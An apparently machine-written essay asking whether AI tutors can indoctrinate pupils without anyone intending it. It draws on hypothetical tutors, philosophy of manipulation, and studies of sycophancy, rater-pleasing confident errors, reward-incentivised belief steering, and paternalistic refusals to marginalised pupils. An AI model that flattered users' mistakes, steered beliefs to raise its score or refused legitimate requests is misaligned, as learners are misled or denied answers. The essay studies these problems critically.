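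The diagram for Tutor B could have three boxes in a row, labelled "lesson", "pupil's belief" and "later score". An arrow runs from the lesson to the belief because one-sided lessons close some pupils' minds. Another runs from the belief to the score because pupils with closed minds return more often. The system has an incentive to influence the belief if arrows lead from its lesson, through the belief, to its score.

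If pupils return only because the lessons are easy to read, the arrow from belief to score disappears, and a new path runs from the lesson to the score through "ease of reading". The lessons still make pupils closed-minded, but the tutor no longer has an incentive to do so.

Tutor C's diagram looks different because raters scored its answers before any pupil read them. A path to the score runs through the rater's belief rather than a pupil's, since an answer can score well by convincing the rater that it is accurate. Carroll and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong. Tutor C's confident tone may have come from this incentive, but the drought explanation came from imitating the training text. Carroll and colleagues warn that people who look only at the objective will miss that kind of influence, and recommend examining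 the whole training setup.

A system will not necessarily act on an incentive. If Tutor B had never produced a one-sided lesson during training, there would have been none to reward. Tutor B might also have settled on another habit that scored fairly well, such as ending each lesson with a puzzle, and never found one that scored higher. A system also has less opportunity to benefit from gradual changes in a pupil when its score covers a single lesson than when it covers a year.

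Carroll and colleagues reserve "intent" for behaviour that results from reasoning or planning about how it will affect some objective, because they want to exclude accidents. A system that tries actions at random during training may give a single one-sided lesson that scores well, without having given it for that reason. Tests of intention like the one Ward and colleagues devised are meant to distinguish such accidents from intended behaviour. Carroll and colleagues also insist that attributing intent to a system does not absolve its designers of responsibility.

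An incentive to change beliefs is not a fault in itself. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises. Its score rises when pupils learn, so it has an incentive to change what they believe, and it would be useless without one. To distinguish this software from Tutor B, one could divide "pupil's belief" into two boxes, one for what the pupil believes and one for whether the pupil would still respond to evidence. A path through the first box is ordinary teaching, while a path that requires the pupil to become less responsive to evidence is the danger.

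Carroll and colleagues discuss dealing with such a path by penalising unwanted influence heavily, or by training the system with a deliberately inaccurate causal model in which its outputs do not affect certain parts of a person's state. Tutor B's developer would have to measure pupils' openness to evidence in order to penalise its loss.

### Whether the score is an aim

AI researchers often talk as if models have goals. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

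Training resembles the pursuit of an aim in some ways. Suppose Tutor B's developer bans heroes and villains from the lessons and trains the model again. Training would probably find something else that brought pupils back, such as flattery or cliffhangers. Finding another way to the same result when the first is blocked is a common sign of purpose. Carroll and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues, who define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Tutor B may not meet this definition on its own if it has only a fixed habit, but Tutor B and its regular retraining together seem to meet it.

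Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, argue against attributing any such purpose to the model. A sycophant flatters people to gain an advantage, they point out, and language models have no interests and no idea of advantage. They call the models "complacent", meaning that the models tend to let users' claims stand because training rewarded agreement. In their view, the updated GPT-4o followed its objective in the simplest way available. They say developers can be sycophants if they use an agreeable model to keep customers happy.

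Their argument relies on the assumption that models have no purposes, so it would not persuade someone who defines intention by what an internal state does in a system. The word "complacent" also fits only some of the cases. It describes a tutor that leaves a pupil's mistake uncorrected, but not Tutor B, which moves undecided pupils to one side of a debate.

A better objection is that Tutor B's score counts return visits and does not measure belief. Even if training aims at return visits, it need not aim at closed minds. A person who closes minds for money chooses that method because they can see it will work. Training makes small adjustments in whatever direction raises the score, without any representation of pupils or their beliefs. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test might still count retraining as aiming at closed minds, since retraining would respond if closed minds stopped raising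 the score. But the training procedure lacks the causal model that their account requires.

The score would be a better candidate if it directly measured closed-mindedness. Suppose a developer trained a tutor by showing each pupil good evidence for a rival account of the nation's founding and rewarding the tutor whenever the pupil still rejected that account. That objective nearly formalizes Snook's definition of indoctrination. But if the developer knew what the objective rewarded, the intention test already applies to the developer.

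A developer who writes such a formula by mistake is harder to classify. A company that wants pupils to remember their lessons might reward a tutor when pupils still give the taught answer a year later, even after reading arguments against it. The company means to reward good memory, but its score also rewards unshakeable belief. This is the strongest case for thinking that an objective can have an aim that no person has. Even here, it seems more natural to say that the company measured the wrong thing than that its formula intended something, just as we don't say that a badly written exam wants candidates to guess because it rewards guessing.

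Training objectives therefore do not supply the aim that the intention test requires. They can still change how people think, and researchers have begun to measure this. A biased answer may not change its reader's opinion, or may change it only until the reader hears the other side, and in neither case has it been shown to produce an unshakeable belief.

### Tutors that agree with pupils' mistakes

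Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested whether AI tutors keep correcting a pupil who presses them to agree. They wrote no slant into the tutors' instructions. They used language models to help assemble 360 common mistakes in mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. In each conversation, a scripted pupil states a mistake, the tutor replies, the pupil pushes back, and the tutor replies again. They scored only the second reply.

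The pupil pushes back by using advanced terms that don't suit the lesson, citing an authority such as class notes, or asking not to be told they are wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors. The tutors gave way in 14.1% of 4,529 usable replies. The two models had almost the same overall rate but different weaknesses.

| How the pupil pushes back | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
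|---|---|---|
| Advanced terms | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Notes or another authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Appeal to feelings | 18.1% | 8.9% |

The overall rate depends heavily on human judgment. The two language models that played the tutors first marked every reply, and GPT-5.2 never marked its own replies as giving way. Kasneci and Kasneci then settled the 530 disagreements themselves, and about four-fifths of the failures they counted came from these. They also checked 98 replies that both models had passed and judged ten of them to be failures. If that proportion held for all the replies that both models passed, the true rate would be about 23%, though 98 is a small sample.

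Some of this giving way may be good teaching. Kasneci and Kasneci accept that a tutor can reasonably follow a teacher's notation or soften a correction for an anxious pupil. They count a reply as a failure only if it endorses or substantially blurs a mistake the tutor should have corrected.

These results show biased output, but no real pupils took part, and Kasneci and Kasneci say they have not shown lasting misconceptions. The tutor also supports whatever mistake the pupil brings, so the bias has no fixed direction. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that feedback of this kind may harm less knowledgeable students while helping those who already know more. It also notes that little research has studied this in real multi-turn conversations.

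### One revolution, five pupils

*The Paternalistic Filter*, by Popovici, Ionascu and Dumitran, reports a bias that depended on the pupil. They had four models act as history tutors and collected 1,800 responses about the Romanian Revolution of 1989, which overthrew the country's communist government. Historians still debate whether the revolution was partly a coup.

*Anonymized Dataset for The Paternalistic Filter in LLM-Mediated History Education* (2026) used GPT-OSS, LLaMA, Deepseek and Kimi K2. The researchers described one of five pupils in the system prompt: a baseline pupil, a Roma pupil, a Hungarian pupil, or one from a high or low socio-economic tier. They then asked the models for a general explanation, causes and consequences, or a score from 1 to 10 for how well justified an account was.

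Popovici and colleagues report that models with safety training refused 76.7% of requests from the low-tier pupil. Pupils from marginalised groups were a third as likely to be told about complexities such as the coup theory. LLaMA's ratio of words about victims to words about politics was five times as high with Roma pupils as with more privileged ones.

A model may treat a description of a pupil as a cue to hide the coup theory from them, even though the description doesn't order it to. Tutor A was instructed to leave out rival accounts, but here something similar happened to some pupils without such an instruction. A teacher who looked at only one pupil's screen would have no reason to suspect the omission.

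The audit also examined only what models wrote for imaginary pupils, so it shows biased output but not its effect on real pupils' beliefs. A refusal leaves a pupil without an answer, but it doesn't give them a fixed belief. Even a pupil who only ever hears one account may not have a closed mind, because they might abandon that account the first time they hear an objection.

### Readers whose opinions changed

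Two experiments went further and measured people's opinions or confidence. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 that called for more teaching about ethnic minorities. Some read Wikipedia's summaries. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to act as a historian and teacher, without asking for any slant. The AI summaries were factually accurate. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

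Readers of the AI summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for Wikipedia's readers, a small difference of 0.14 standard deviations. When the researchers deliberately gave GPT-4o a conservative outlook, readers of its summaries averaged 3.36. With a liberal outlook, the average was 3.67. The slant that nobody requested therefore moved readers about half as far from the Wikipedia average as the deliberate liberal slant did, and about as far as the conservative slant moved them in the opposite direction.

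This study is the closest real counterpart to Tutor C. It shows that readers' opinions changed, but not which source was closer to the truth, since one could equally say that Wikipedia made its readers more conservative than GPT-4o would have. The main experiment covered only two events, though GPT-4o also tended to write liberal summaries of many similar ones. Shu and colleagues did not report whether the difference lasted or what happened when readers encountered opposing views.

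Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied how agreement can make people more confident without making them better informed. In their version of a classic puzzle, 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot then gave them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The true rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two".

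Even a perfectly rational person could go wrong here, as some invented figures show. Suppose Maya gives the narrow rule a probability of 0.8 and the true rule 0.2, and a sequence like 8-10-12 is ten times as likely under the narrow rule. She tells the chatbot her guess, and it replies with 8-10-12 because that fits. If she treats the sequence as independent evidence, her odds in favor of the narrow rule rise from 4:1 to 40:1, a confidence of about 0.98. A second such sequence takes her confidence above 0.99. But the chatbot chose both sequences to fit her guess, so she has learned nothing about the rule. A chatbot that ignored her guess would usually have produced something like 14-2-40, which would have refuted the narrow rule.

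Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. If people guess rules in proportion to how probable they think each one is, and the chatbot draws its examples from the rule they guess, the average probability they give to each rule stays the same after the example. In Maya's case, a crowd who began with her probabilities would still give the narrow rule 0.8 on average. Most would be surer of it and a few would have abandoned it, so individuals would become more certain without the crowd getting any closer to the truth.

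In the experiment, GPT-5.1 had roughly the predicted effect without being told to agree. Only 5.9% of its users found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. Its users' confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale, while the other group's fell by 56.8. The results were similar when the researchers told the model to confirm people's guesses, with 8.4% finding the rule and confidence rising by 9.5 points.

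This is good evidence that an ordinary chatbot can make people more confident in a mistake, at least in a low-stakes puzzle that took a few minutes. Batista and Griffiths did not then show the overconfident group a sequence that broke the rule they had guessed. The people who saw random sequences became much less confident when their guesses failed, so it was not hard to make people doubt their guesses before a chatbot had confirmed them.

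### Experiments in which someone had an aim

Many other experiments use chatbots that researchers have instructed to persuade. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes influence that comes from a system's training or design from influence that comes from an explicit objective, and tests the latter. Experiments with instructed chatbots cannot show that steering happens without an aim, but they can help show how steering affects people.

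A transcript is a poor guide to its effect on the reader. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask chatbots for everyday advice, and some of the chatbots had hidden objectives. Existing automated methods for detecting manipulative tactics did not predict how far people's beliefs moved. Knowing that a tutor gave way in 14.1% of replies is therefore not enough to infer how many pupils would come away believing their mistakes.

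Karell, the senior researcher on the history summaries, said in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the summaries' modest effects could compound in people who often use chatbots for facts. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In an experiment with 3,160 people, one group used a chatbot for eight weeks that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Their attitudes moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group after a single openly persuasive conversation.

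Tutor B's case is different because its syllabus includes nuclear power, while a user of a general chatbot may rarely mention economic policy. Kalla's chatbot also argued against opinions people already held, whereas many pupils have no opinion when they start a topic. The result still counts against assuming that a small slant must become a large one over time.

In other experiments, people resisted persuasion better when they learned that a chatbot had an aim. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing a chatbot's persuasive purpose reduced the average change in attitude from about 13 points to 6.3. Smith and colleagues warned some of their 488 participants about tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, and those participants' beliefs moved 78% less. Tutor B's developer has no persuasive purpose to disclose. It could tell pupils that it trained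 the tutor to get them to return, but they would have to work out for themselves how this might affect a lesson on nuclear power.

### The missing evidence of unshakeable belief

As of late 2026, no published study appears to show that steering nobody requested has left anyone with an unshakeable belief. To show this, researchers would need to run the hypothetical Tutor B trial with real pupils and count how many dismiss good evidence after each kind of lesson.

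A change of opinion does not show that a mind has closed, even if the change lasts. Someone can hold an opinion for years because nobody challenges it, and give it up at the first good argument. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports such changes after conversations with a chatbot set up to shift people's moral judgments, though participants found it no more convincing than a neutral one. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a small experiment with 83 people, 59% of those who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those who talked to a balanced one.

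The closest test of resistance to evidence used chatbots with instructions to mislead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first of four experiments, with 1,092 participants, GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for the theory with some participants and against it with the others. Belief among those who heard the case for it rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The second experiment found a similar rise and fall with the standard GPT-4o.

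On average, then, these beliefs were far from unshakeable. But the average could hide a minority who didn't change their minds, and indoctrination may affect only some pupils in a class. The correction also came right after a single conversation and told people they had been misled. Tutor B's pupils have a year of lessons from a source their school endorses, and they may read the case for nuclear power in a newspaper that doesn't mention their tutor.

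A company with a widely used tutor could run such a trial on lessons it already gives, but outsiders would find it harder. Carroll and colleagues observe that measuring how post and video recommendation systems affect users generally requires the owner's permission, and that owners rarely give it when the results could damage their reputation.

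## Manipulation without intent and whether the argument carries over to indoctrination

A training objective is not an aim, so perhaps nobody meets the intention test in Tutor B's case. Philosophers who study manipulation face the same difficulty with recommendation software, which can exploit its users' weaknesses even though nobody designed it to. Carroll and colleagues focus on manipulation without explicit human intent, and several philosophers have argued that manipulation doesn't require intent at all. If indoctrination is similar enough to manipulation, it may not require intent either.

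Manipulation and indoctrination are not obviously similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates everyday manipulation, such as guilt trips and peer pressure, from "global" manipulation, which reprograms most of a person's mind, for example through radical indoctrination. It notes that few people have explored how the two kinds are related. The three tutors fall somewhere between them, since each closes pupils' minds on one subject and leaves the rest of their thinking alone.

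### How much intent manipulation requires

The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that manipulation, like a crime, has a mental component. Manipulators intend to get someone to do something, and they show too little concern for that person as an agent who can weigh reasons and decide. They need not think of what they are doing as manipulation, or even be aware of this intention.

Baron's requirement is easier to meet than Snook's. Suppose a teacher wants a class to believe that nuclear power is dangerous, and shows them frightening films because fear works quickly. The teacher manipulates the class in Baron's sense, even if he never considers whether the belief would survive contrary evidence. Tutor B's developer might also meet the requirement, because it intends pupils to come back and trains the tutor to do whatever makes them return. But the developer would then be manipulating pupils into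 returning, not into opposing nuclear power.

Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them into feeling guilty, even though she doesn't consciously intend to. Manne even thinks that people can manipulate others while consciously intending not to. But she doubts that Joan's presents would count as manipulation without some manipulative end, perhaps an unconscious one. The example is therefore little help with Tutor B, which may have no motives at all, conscious or unconscious.

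Joan's case is more of a problem for Snook. He argued from words like "lying" and "murdering" that indoctrination must be intentional. "Manipulating" is more like "indoctrinating" than "murdering" is, since both words are used to criticise a way of influencing people. If Joan manipulates her relatives, a word of this sort can apply to someone who has no conscious intention of doing what it describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a reason not to deny that she manipulates them. It points out that children seem to manipulate people when they are too young to form complicated intentions, and that a theory which ruled this out would be hard to believe.

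Anne Barnhill and Allen Wood define manipulation by the kind of influence, not by the manipulator's state of mind. For Barnhill, manipulating people means directly influencing their beliefs, desires or emotions so that these fall short of the relevant ideals, typically against the people's own interests. She leaves open whether intent is also necessary, but Wood thinks it is not. He thinks manipulation bypasses or disrupts a person's own way of making decisions, and that an institution can do this without a manipulator. His examples are the free market and advertising as a whole, which he thinks encourage people to consider only themselves and the immediate future.

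Baron replied that advertisers manipulate people, but that it is a stretch to say the institution of advertising does. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and colleagues discuss the exchange in *Manipulative machines*, a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). They find her reply more convincing for advertising than for the market, where it would be hard to identify any person or group responsible for the effects Wood describes.

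### A streak of mud and a stranger

Pepp and colleagues show that definitions based only on influence count too much as manipulation. In one of their examples, Jane has avoided cracks in the pavement since she learned a rhyme about them as a child. She mistakes a thin, straight streak of mud for a crack, so she forms a false belief, feels afraid for no good reason, and wants to step around it. In another, Daniel has recently left a relationship that centered on drinking. While shopping, he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he suddenly wants to buy alcohol. The mud and the stranger both lead someone to fall short of Barnhill's ideals, but neither manipulates anyone.

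To exclude such cases, Pepp and colleagues add the condition that a feature or behaviour manipulates someone only if its tendency to influence people in that way is part of the reason it is there. Jane's fear of cracks has nothing to do with why the mud looks like a crack, and Daniel's history has nothing to do with the stranger's face. But Joan gives extravagant presents partly because they make neglectful relatives feel guilty, even if she would never admit it. Advertisers also repeat jingles partly because repetition gets people to buy things on a passing impulse. Pepp and colleagues concede that their explanations of advertising and capitalism are greatly simplified, but they think Wood's examples would be much less plausible if nothing like these explanations were true.

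The condition relies on the idea of a function, an effect of a feature that helps explain why the feature exists, whether or not anyone intended it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is a function, because only pumping helps explain why animals have hearts. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) applies the idea to websites that make it hard to cancel a subscription, a design whose function is to lock customers in. He also mentions Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, who said that the company knew it was exploiting a weakness in human psychology. Even in that case, Klenk thinks, anyone's intention is only tenuously connected to the influence on a particular user, while the function of the design is clear.

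Tutor B has an incentive to close pupils' minds if doing so would raise its score, even if it never does. But closing minds is a function of its lessons only if that effect helped to produce those lessons.

In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), Pepp and colleagues imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds software to recommend videos and advertisements that users will find interesting, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the software shows Americans of every political outlook far-right videos that call for insurrection, along with gun advertisements. Some viewers like the videos, while others are repelled but can't stop watching. The engineer did not expect this. Pepp and colleagues conclude that the engineer does not manipulate people but the software does, since it shows these videos partly because they keep people watching longer than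 they would rationally choose to.

One could object that training responded only to viewing time, not to whether viewers were choosing rationally. The objection fails for viewers who hated the videos, since their revulsion kept them watching. It is stronger for a viewer who would have chosen the same videos after calm reflection. The harmful influence counts as a function only if it helps increase viewing time. If it merely accompanies whatever increases viewing time, it is a side effect, like the noise a heart makes as it pumps blood.

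### Three ways to call a machine manipulative

Pepp and colleagues describe three strategies for making sense of the claim that machines manipulate people, none of which requires deciding whether machines have minds. The simplest is to argue that the existing concept of manipulation covers machines. If manipulation is a kind of influence with a certain function, recommendation software can manipulate people in the ordinary sense of the word. But many philosophers, including Baron and Manne, believe the concept includes a motive.

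Another strategy is to accept that machines can't manipulate anyone but keep speaking as if they can. A detective may say that a crime scene "suggests" a burglary without implying that it has a mind, because the scene can be evidence much as a witness's statement can. Calling software manipulative could likewise help people predict what it will do, or decide who should be held responsible for the harm. Pepp and colleagues note that such talk could also mislead, and that someone who adopts this strategy might decide to drop it.

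The remaining strategy, which Pepp and colleagues find the most promising, is to ask what the concept of manipulation is for and revise it to serve that purpose better. They think one purpose is to identify repeated sources of harmful influence so that people can block them. There is little point in guarding against streaks of mud, because each affects hardly anyone and the next will look different. They add that a concept that doesn't require intention would help regulators, who could assess what a system does without making fallible judgments about anyone's state of mind.

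This is a good argument for having some concept of systematic harmful influence. It is a weaker argument for calling that influence manipulation, since a regulator could restrict recommendation software without deciding whether it manipulates people. Pepp and colleagues themselves suspect that the word covers several related concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that manipulation has no strict definition, only typical features such as exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency and intending to operate people like a mechanism. Software with the first two features but not the intention would then be a less typical case, and there would be no sharp line between manipulation and other influence to settle whether it counted.

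The same strategies are available for "indoctrination", but people want that concept for different purposes. Snook wanted to know whom to blame, while Kazepides wanted a definition that would help people stop indoctrination. A definition based on function would suit Kazepides's purpose better than Snook's. A school board can ask a developer what its training rewarded and refuse to buy the product, but we can know what a lesson's features are for without knowing whom to blame. In the Instagram case, Pepp and colleagues treat the software as the manipulator but say that companies have a duty to take precautions before releasing it.

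### Klenk's indifference view

Klenk proposes a different replacement for intent. He thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to what manipulators are trying to do and too little to what they fail to care about. In the earlier version of his view, set out in *(Online) Manipulation*, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without regard to whether it will reveal any reasons the person has for doing so. A method reveals reasons if it helps people recognise their reasons and respond to them. A picture or a display of emotion can do this, as well as a rational argument.

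One of his examples, taken from the philosopher Moti Gorin, is a politician who gives voters excellent arguments only because she has worked out that such arguments win votes. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, suggests asking whether an influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. The politician would have kept the same method as long as it still won votes, so she is manipulating people even though nothing she tells them is misleading. Klenk compares this to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike liars, who want people to believe something false, bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true.

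The earlier version still required someone to intend the influence, but Klenk later replaced the intention with a function. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), he writes that YouTube's recommender "wants" people to spend more time on the site only metaphorically, but that the metaphor has a basis in what the system optimises for. The system might offer someone an extremist video because it will probably hold their attention, and whether they have any reason to watch it plays no part. On the indifference view, this is manipulation whatever YouTube's designers intended.

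Klenk sometimes calls this indifference "negligence", but it differs from the negligence in Peterson's test. Peterson asks whether teachers ought to have foreseen that their pupils' minds would close, while Klenk asks why they chose their methods. According to Klenk's *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (2023), a teacher who tries but fails to show pupils the reasons for a belief is not manipulating them, but a teacher who has some other goal and reveals good reasons by chance is manipulating them.

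The view also seems to count too much as manipulation. Klenk accepts that parents who distract a toddler to get a coat on are manipulating the child, and he allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that some rival definitions would make it manipulative to dress up for a job interview, since the clothes reveal little about what the candidate is usually like. Klenk's definition has the same problem if the candidate chooses the suit only because it will impress.

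He replies that manipulation is not wrong by definition, since parents may properly manipulate small children, and that whether it is wrong depends on what people in a particular situation owe one another. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes "manipulation" a much weaker accusation than usual. It would be harder to say the same about "indoctrination". McGucken did in 1937, when he compared religious teaching to the multiplication table, but few people now use the word without implying blame.

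Generative AI makes the problem worse, and Klenk admits that he has not yet found a way to recognise manipulation by these systems without classifying too many of them as manipulative. A language model learns to write by predicting text, and that objective does not include revealing reasons. If this were enough for manipulation, a model would manipulate people even when it gave them a recipe. Klenk can exclude some of these cases because he considers only influence whose purpose or function is to affect people, and predicting the next word has no such function. But developers then train models on people's ratings, and an answer earns a high rating by affecting the rater.

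### Closing minds as a function

We can apply Pepp and colleagues' condition to indoctrination by treating unshakeable belief as the relevant influence. A feature of teaching then indoctrinates only if it tends to leave pupils with unshakeable beliefs and the teaching has that feature partly because of this tendency.

Suppose the schools in a valley once taught the local faith in different ways. The schools that let children argue lost their congregations and closed, while those that had children chant the answers survived. Three centuries later, a teacher has the class chant because the school has always done so. The teacher has never wondered how firmly the children will believe what they chant, and behind the curriculum there is no "real indoctrinator" of the kind White imagined. But the chanting has survived because it closes minds. Many people would call this indoctrination, although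 it fails the intention test.

The condition also handles the seven times table better than Snook does. Snook could excuse a teacher who foresees that chanting will produce unshakeable belief only on the grounds that rote learning is unavoidable. If schools have children chant their tables because it makes recall quick, that belief is a side effect, and the condition is not met.

Tutor A meets this condition. The supplier instructed the tutor to reassure doubters and leave out rival accounts because this would put the official account beyond question. The verdict would change only if the tutor would have given the same lessons without those instructions.

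For Tutor B, whether the condition is met depends on why pupils return. In the original figures, one-sided lessons scored higher because they closed minds. Training made them common for that reason, so closing minds is one of their functions. If pupils return because the lessons are easy to read, training would have made the same lessons common even if they had closed no minds, so the condition is not met.

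Ward and colleagues' definition of intention gave the same two verdicts, but only on the assumption that Tutor B acts on a causal model of its pupils. The function condition doesn't need that assumption. A tutor that has only learned a fixed habit can meet it, because the condition depends on how training produced the habit. To test for this, the developer could measure how many extra return visits closed minds produce, subtract them from the score, and train the tutor again, rather than search the model for a representation of closed minds. If one-sided lessons then became rare, closing minds was probably part of the reason the tutor had given them.

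Tutor C does not meet the condition. It gives drought as the cause of the famine because most of its training text does, and it would do so whether or not this made anyone closed-minded. Its confident tone may have a function, since raters may have found confident answers more convincing, but an answer can convince raters without making them unresponsive to evidence.

This verdict assumes that the explanation stops at the training text. Suppose most of that text blames drought because colonial officials spread this account to put their own grain policy beyond question. Their success would then partly explain Tutor C's lessons a century later. Pepp and colleagues require only a partial explanation and don't say how far back it may go. If it may go back to the officials, it seems wrong to single out Tutor C as the indoctrinator. It seems more natural to blame the officials or, on a system-based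 account, the whole chain of officials, publishers and schools. If the explanation has to stop at the tutor's own training and instructions, Tutor C again doesn't count as indoctrinating.

### The three tutors and indifference to reasons

Tutor A is manipulative on Klenk's view, because the ministry wants pupils to believe the official account and chose reassurance and omission for their effectiveness. Suppose the ministry then finds that sound historical arguments are more effective with teenagers, and has the supplier use those instead. Klenk would still call this manipulation, as in the politician's case. Snook would still call it indoctrination, because the ministry still wants pupils to keep the belief whatever the evidence. But pupils who have worked through sound arguments may be better at judging new evidence, so it is no longer clear that the lessons indoctrinate them.

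Tutor B's training selected lessons by how often pupils returned, and whether a lesson showed them reasons made no difference. The tutor is therefore indifferent to reasons, whether pupils return because their minds are closed or because the lessons are easy to read. It would have been just as indifferent if balanced lessons had brought pupils back most often. It would then have presented both sides of the nuclear debate, and most pupils would have kept an open mind. Klenk's view implies that even these lessons are manipulative, since they reveal good reasons only by luck. Even if he is right, it would be absurd to call them indoctrination.

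Tutor C is harder to classify than it looks. Its training objective rewards clear and accurate answers. If raters gave credit for explaining why an answer was right, the tutor's lessons are something like a sincere attempt to reveal reasons, though the attempt failed on this topic. If raters checked only the conclusions, the tutor is indifferent to reasons even when its lessons are correct. Klenk might add that the drought explanation is not manipulation in either case, because Tutor C took it from its sources and not from anything that rewarded an effect on people.

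| Tutor | Many minds closed? | Does closing minds help explain the lessons? | Does showing reasons help explain the lessons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tutor B, if closed minds bring pupils back | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tutor B, if easy reading brings pupils back | Yes | No | No |
| Tutor B, if balanced lessons had scored highest | No | No | No |
| Tutor C | Yes | No | Only if raters rewarded explanations |

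### A single choice and a lasting belief

Most examples in the debate about manipulation concern a single decision. In one of Barnhill's, a father tells his daughter Janice that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. He has manipulated her even if she sees the next day what he did and books another ticket. Indoctrination concerns how someone holds a belief over time. If a pupil believes a slanted lesson on Monday but drops the belief on Tuesday after hearing a good objection, the pupil may have been manipulated but doesn't have an unshakeable belief.

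The two claims therefore need different evidence. Viewing times and a record of what the Instagram software recommended might be enough to show that it manipulated people. To show that closing minds is a function of Tutor B's lessons, we would also need to know how pupils respond to contrary evidence months later, and to show that this response affected the score. A score based on return visits within a week leaves little time for a closed mind to affect it. If a pupil's mind closes in June, that can't have caused the return visits that shaped the lessons in May, although the closed minds of earlier pupils could have.

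*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk 2022) draws a distinction that helps with the difference in time. "Manipulation" can refer either to what a manipulator does or to the resulting state of the victim. "Indoctrination" has the same ambiguity. Snook thought the attempt was enough for indoctrination, so he was describing what indoctrinators do. Hand uses the word only for teaching that succeeds, which gives more weight to the state of the pupils.

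Manipulation can occur without intent. Klenk imagines a version of *Othello* with a cyborg as the scheming Iago, and argues that whatever is wrong with Othello's belief would be the same, because it depends on how Iago influenced him, not on what Iago is. But if a bad dream had convinced Othello that Desdemona was unfaithful, his belief would be tragic but not the result of manipulation. Klenk concludes that a victim's behaviour counts as manipulated when an injustice explains it, and that technology can bring about injustices without being an agent.

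On a similar view of indoctrination, Tutor C's pupils might be indoctrinated even though Tutor C does not indoctrinate them. If the drought explanation dominates because officials suppressed the testimony of people who starved, an injustice helps explain what the pupils believe. If it dominates because rainfall records happened to survive a fire and grain accounts did not, the pupils are more like Othello after the dream. But injustice cannot be enough for indoctrination. A pupil who believes the officials' story but would give it up on seeing the grain accounts has suffered the same injustice and still has an open mind.

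Authority is another difference. Janice's father has some power over her, but strangers and advertisers also manipulate people, who can often walk away. Pupils usually can't leave a lesson, and they have good reason to trust what a school teaches them, because they could learn very little otherwise. A teacher can therefore close their minds without tricks or pressure, just by repeating a claim often enough and never mentioning an alternative. Neither Barnhill's definition nor Wood's clearly covers this, since it is usually rational for a child to trust a teacher.

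A teacher's authority also raises the standard of care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship. A marketer who puts up a poster about a medicine owes passers-by little more than accuracy, but much of a teacher's job is helping pupils understand reasons. Klenk thinks that adults owe children more reasons as the children grow older. This fits Hare's example of a parent who refuses to discuss hitting with a four-year-old but plans to discuss it later. An AI tutor that is as indifferent to reasons with sixteen-year-olds as with six-year-olds wrongs the older pupils more.

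### Bad teaching or indoctrination

A teacher can fail at the job without indoctrinating anyone. The history teacher who drills one explanation of the First World War to raise examination marks doesn't care whether the drill shows pupils any reasons to believe it. If the pupils forget the explanation over the summer, they have had a bad teacher, but they have no unshakeable belief. Judged by its results, the version of Tutor B that gives balanced lessons is not even a bad teacher.

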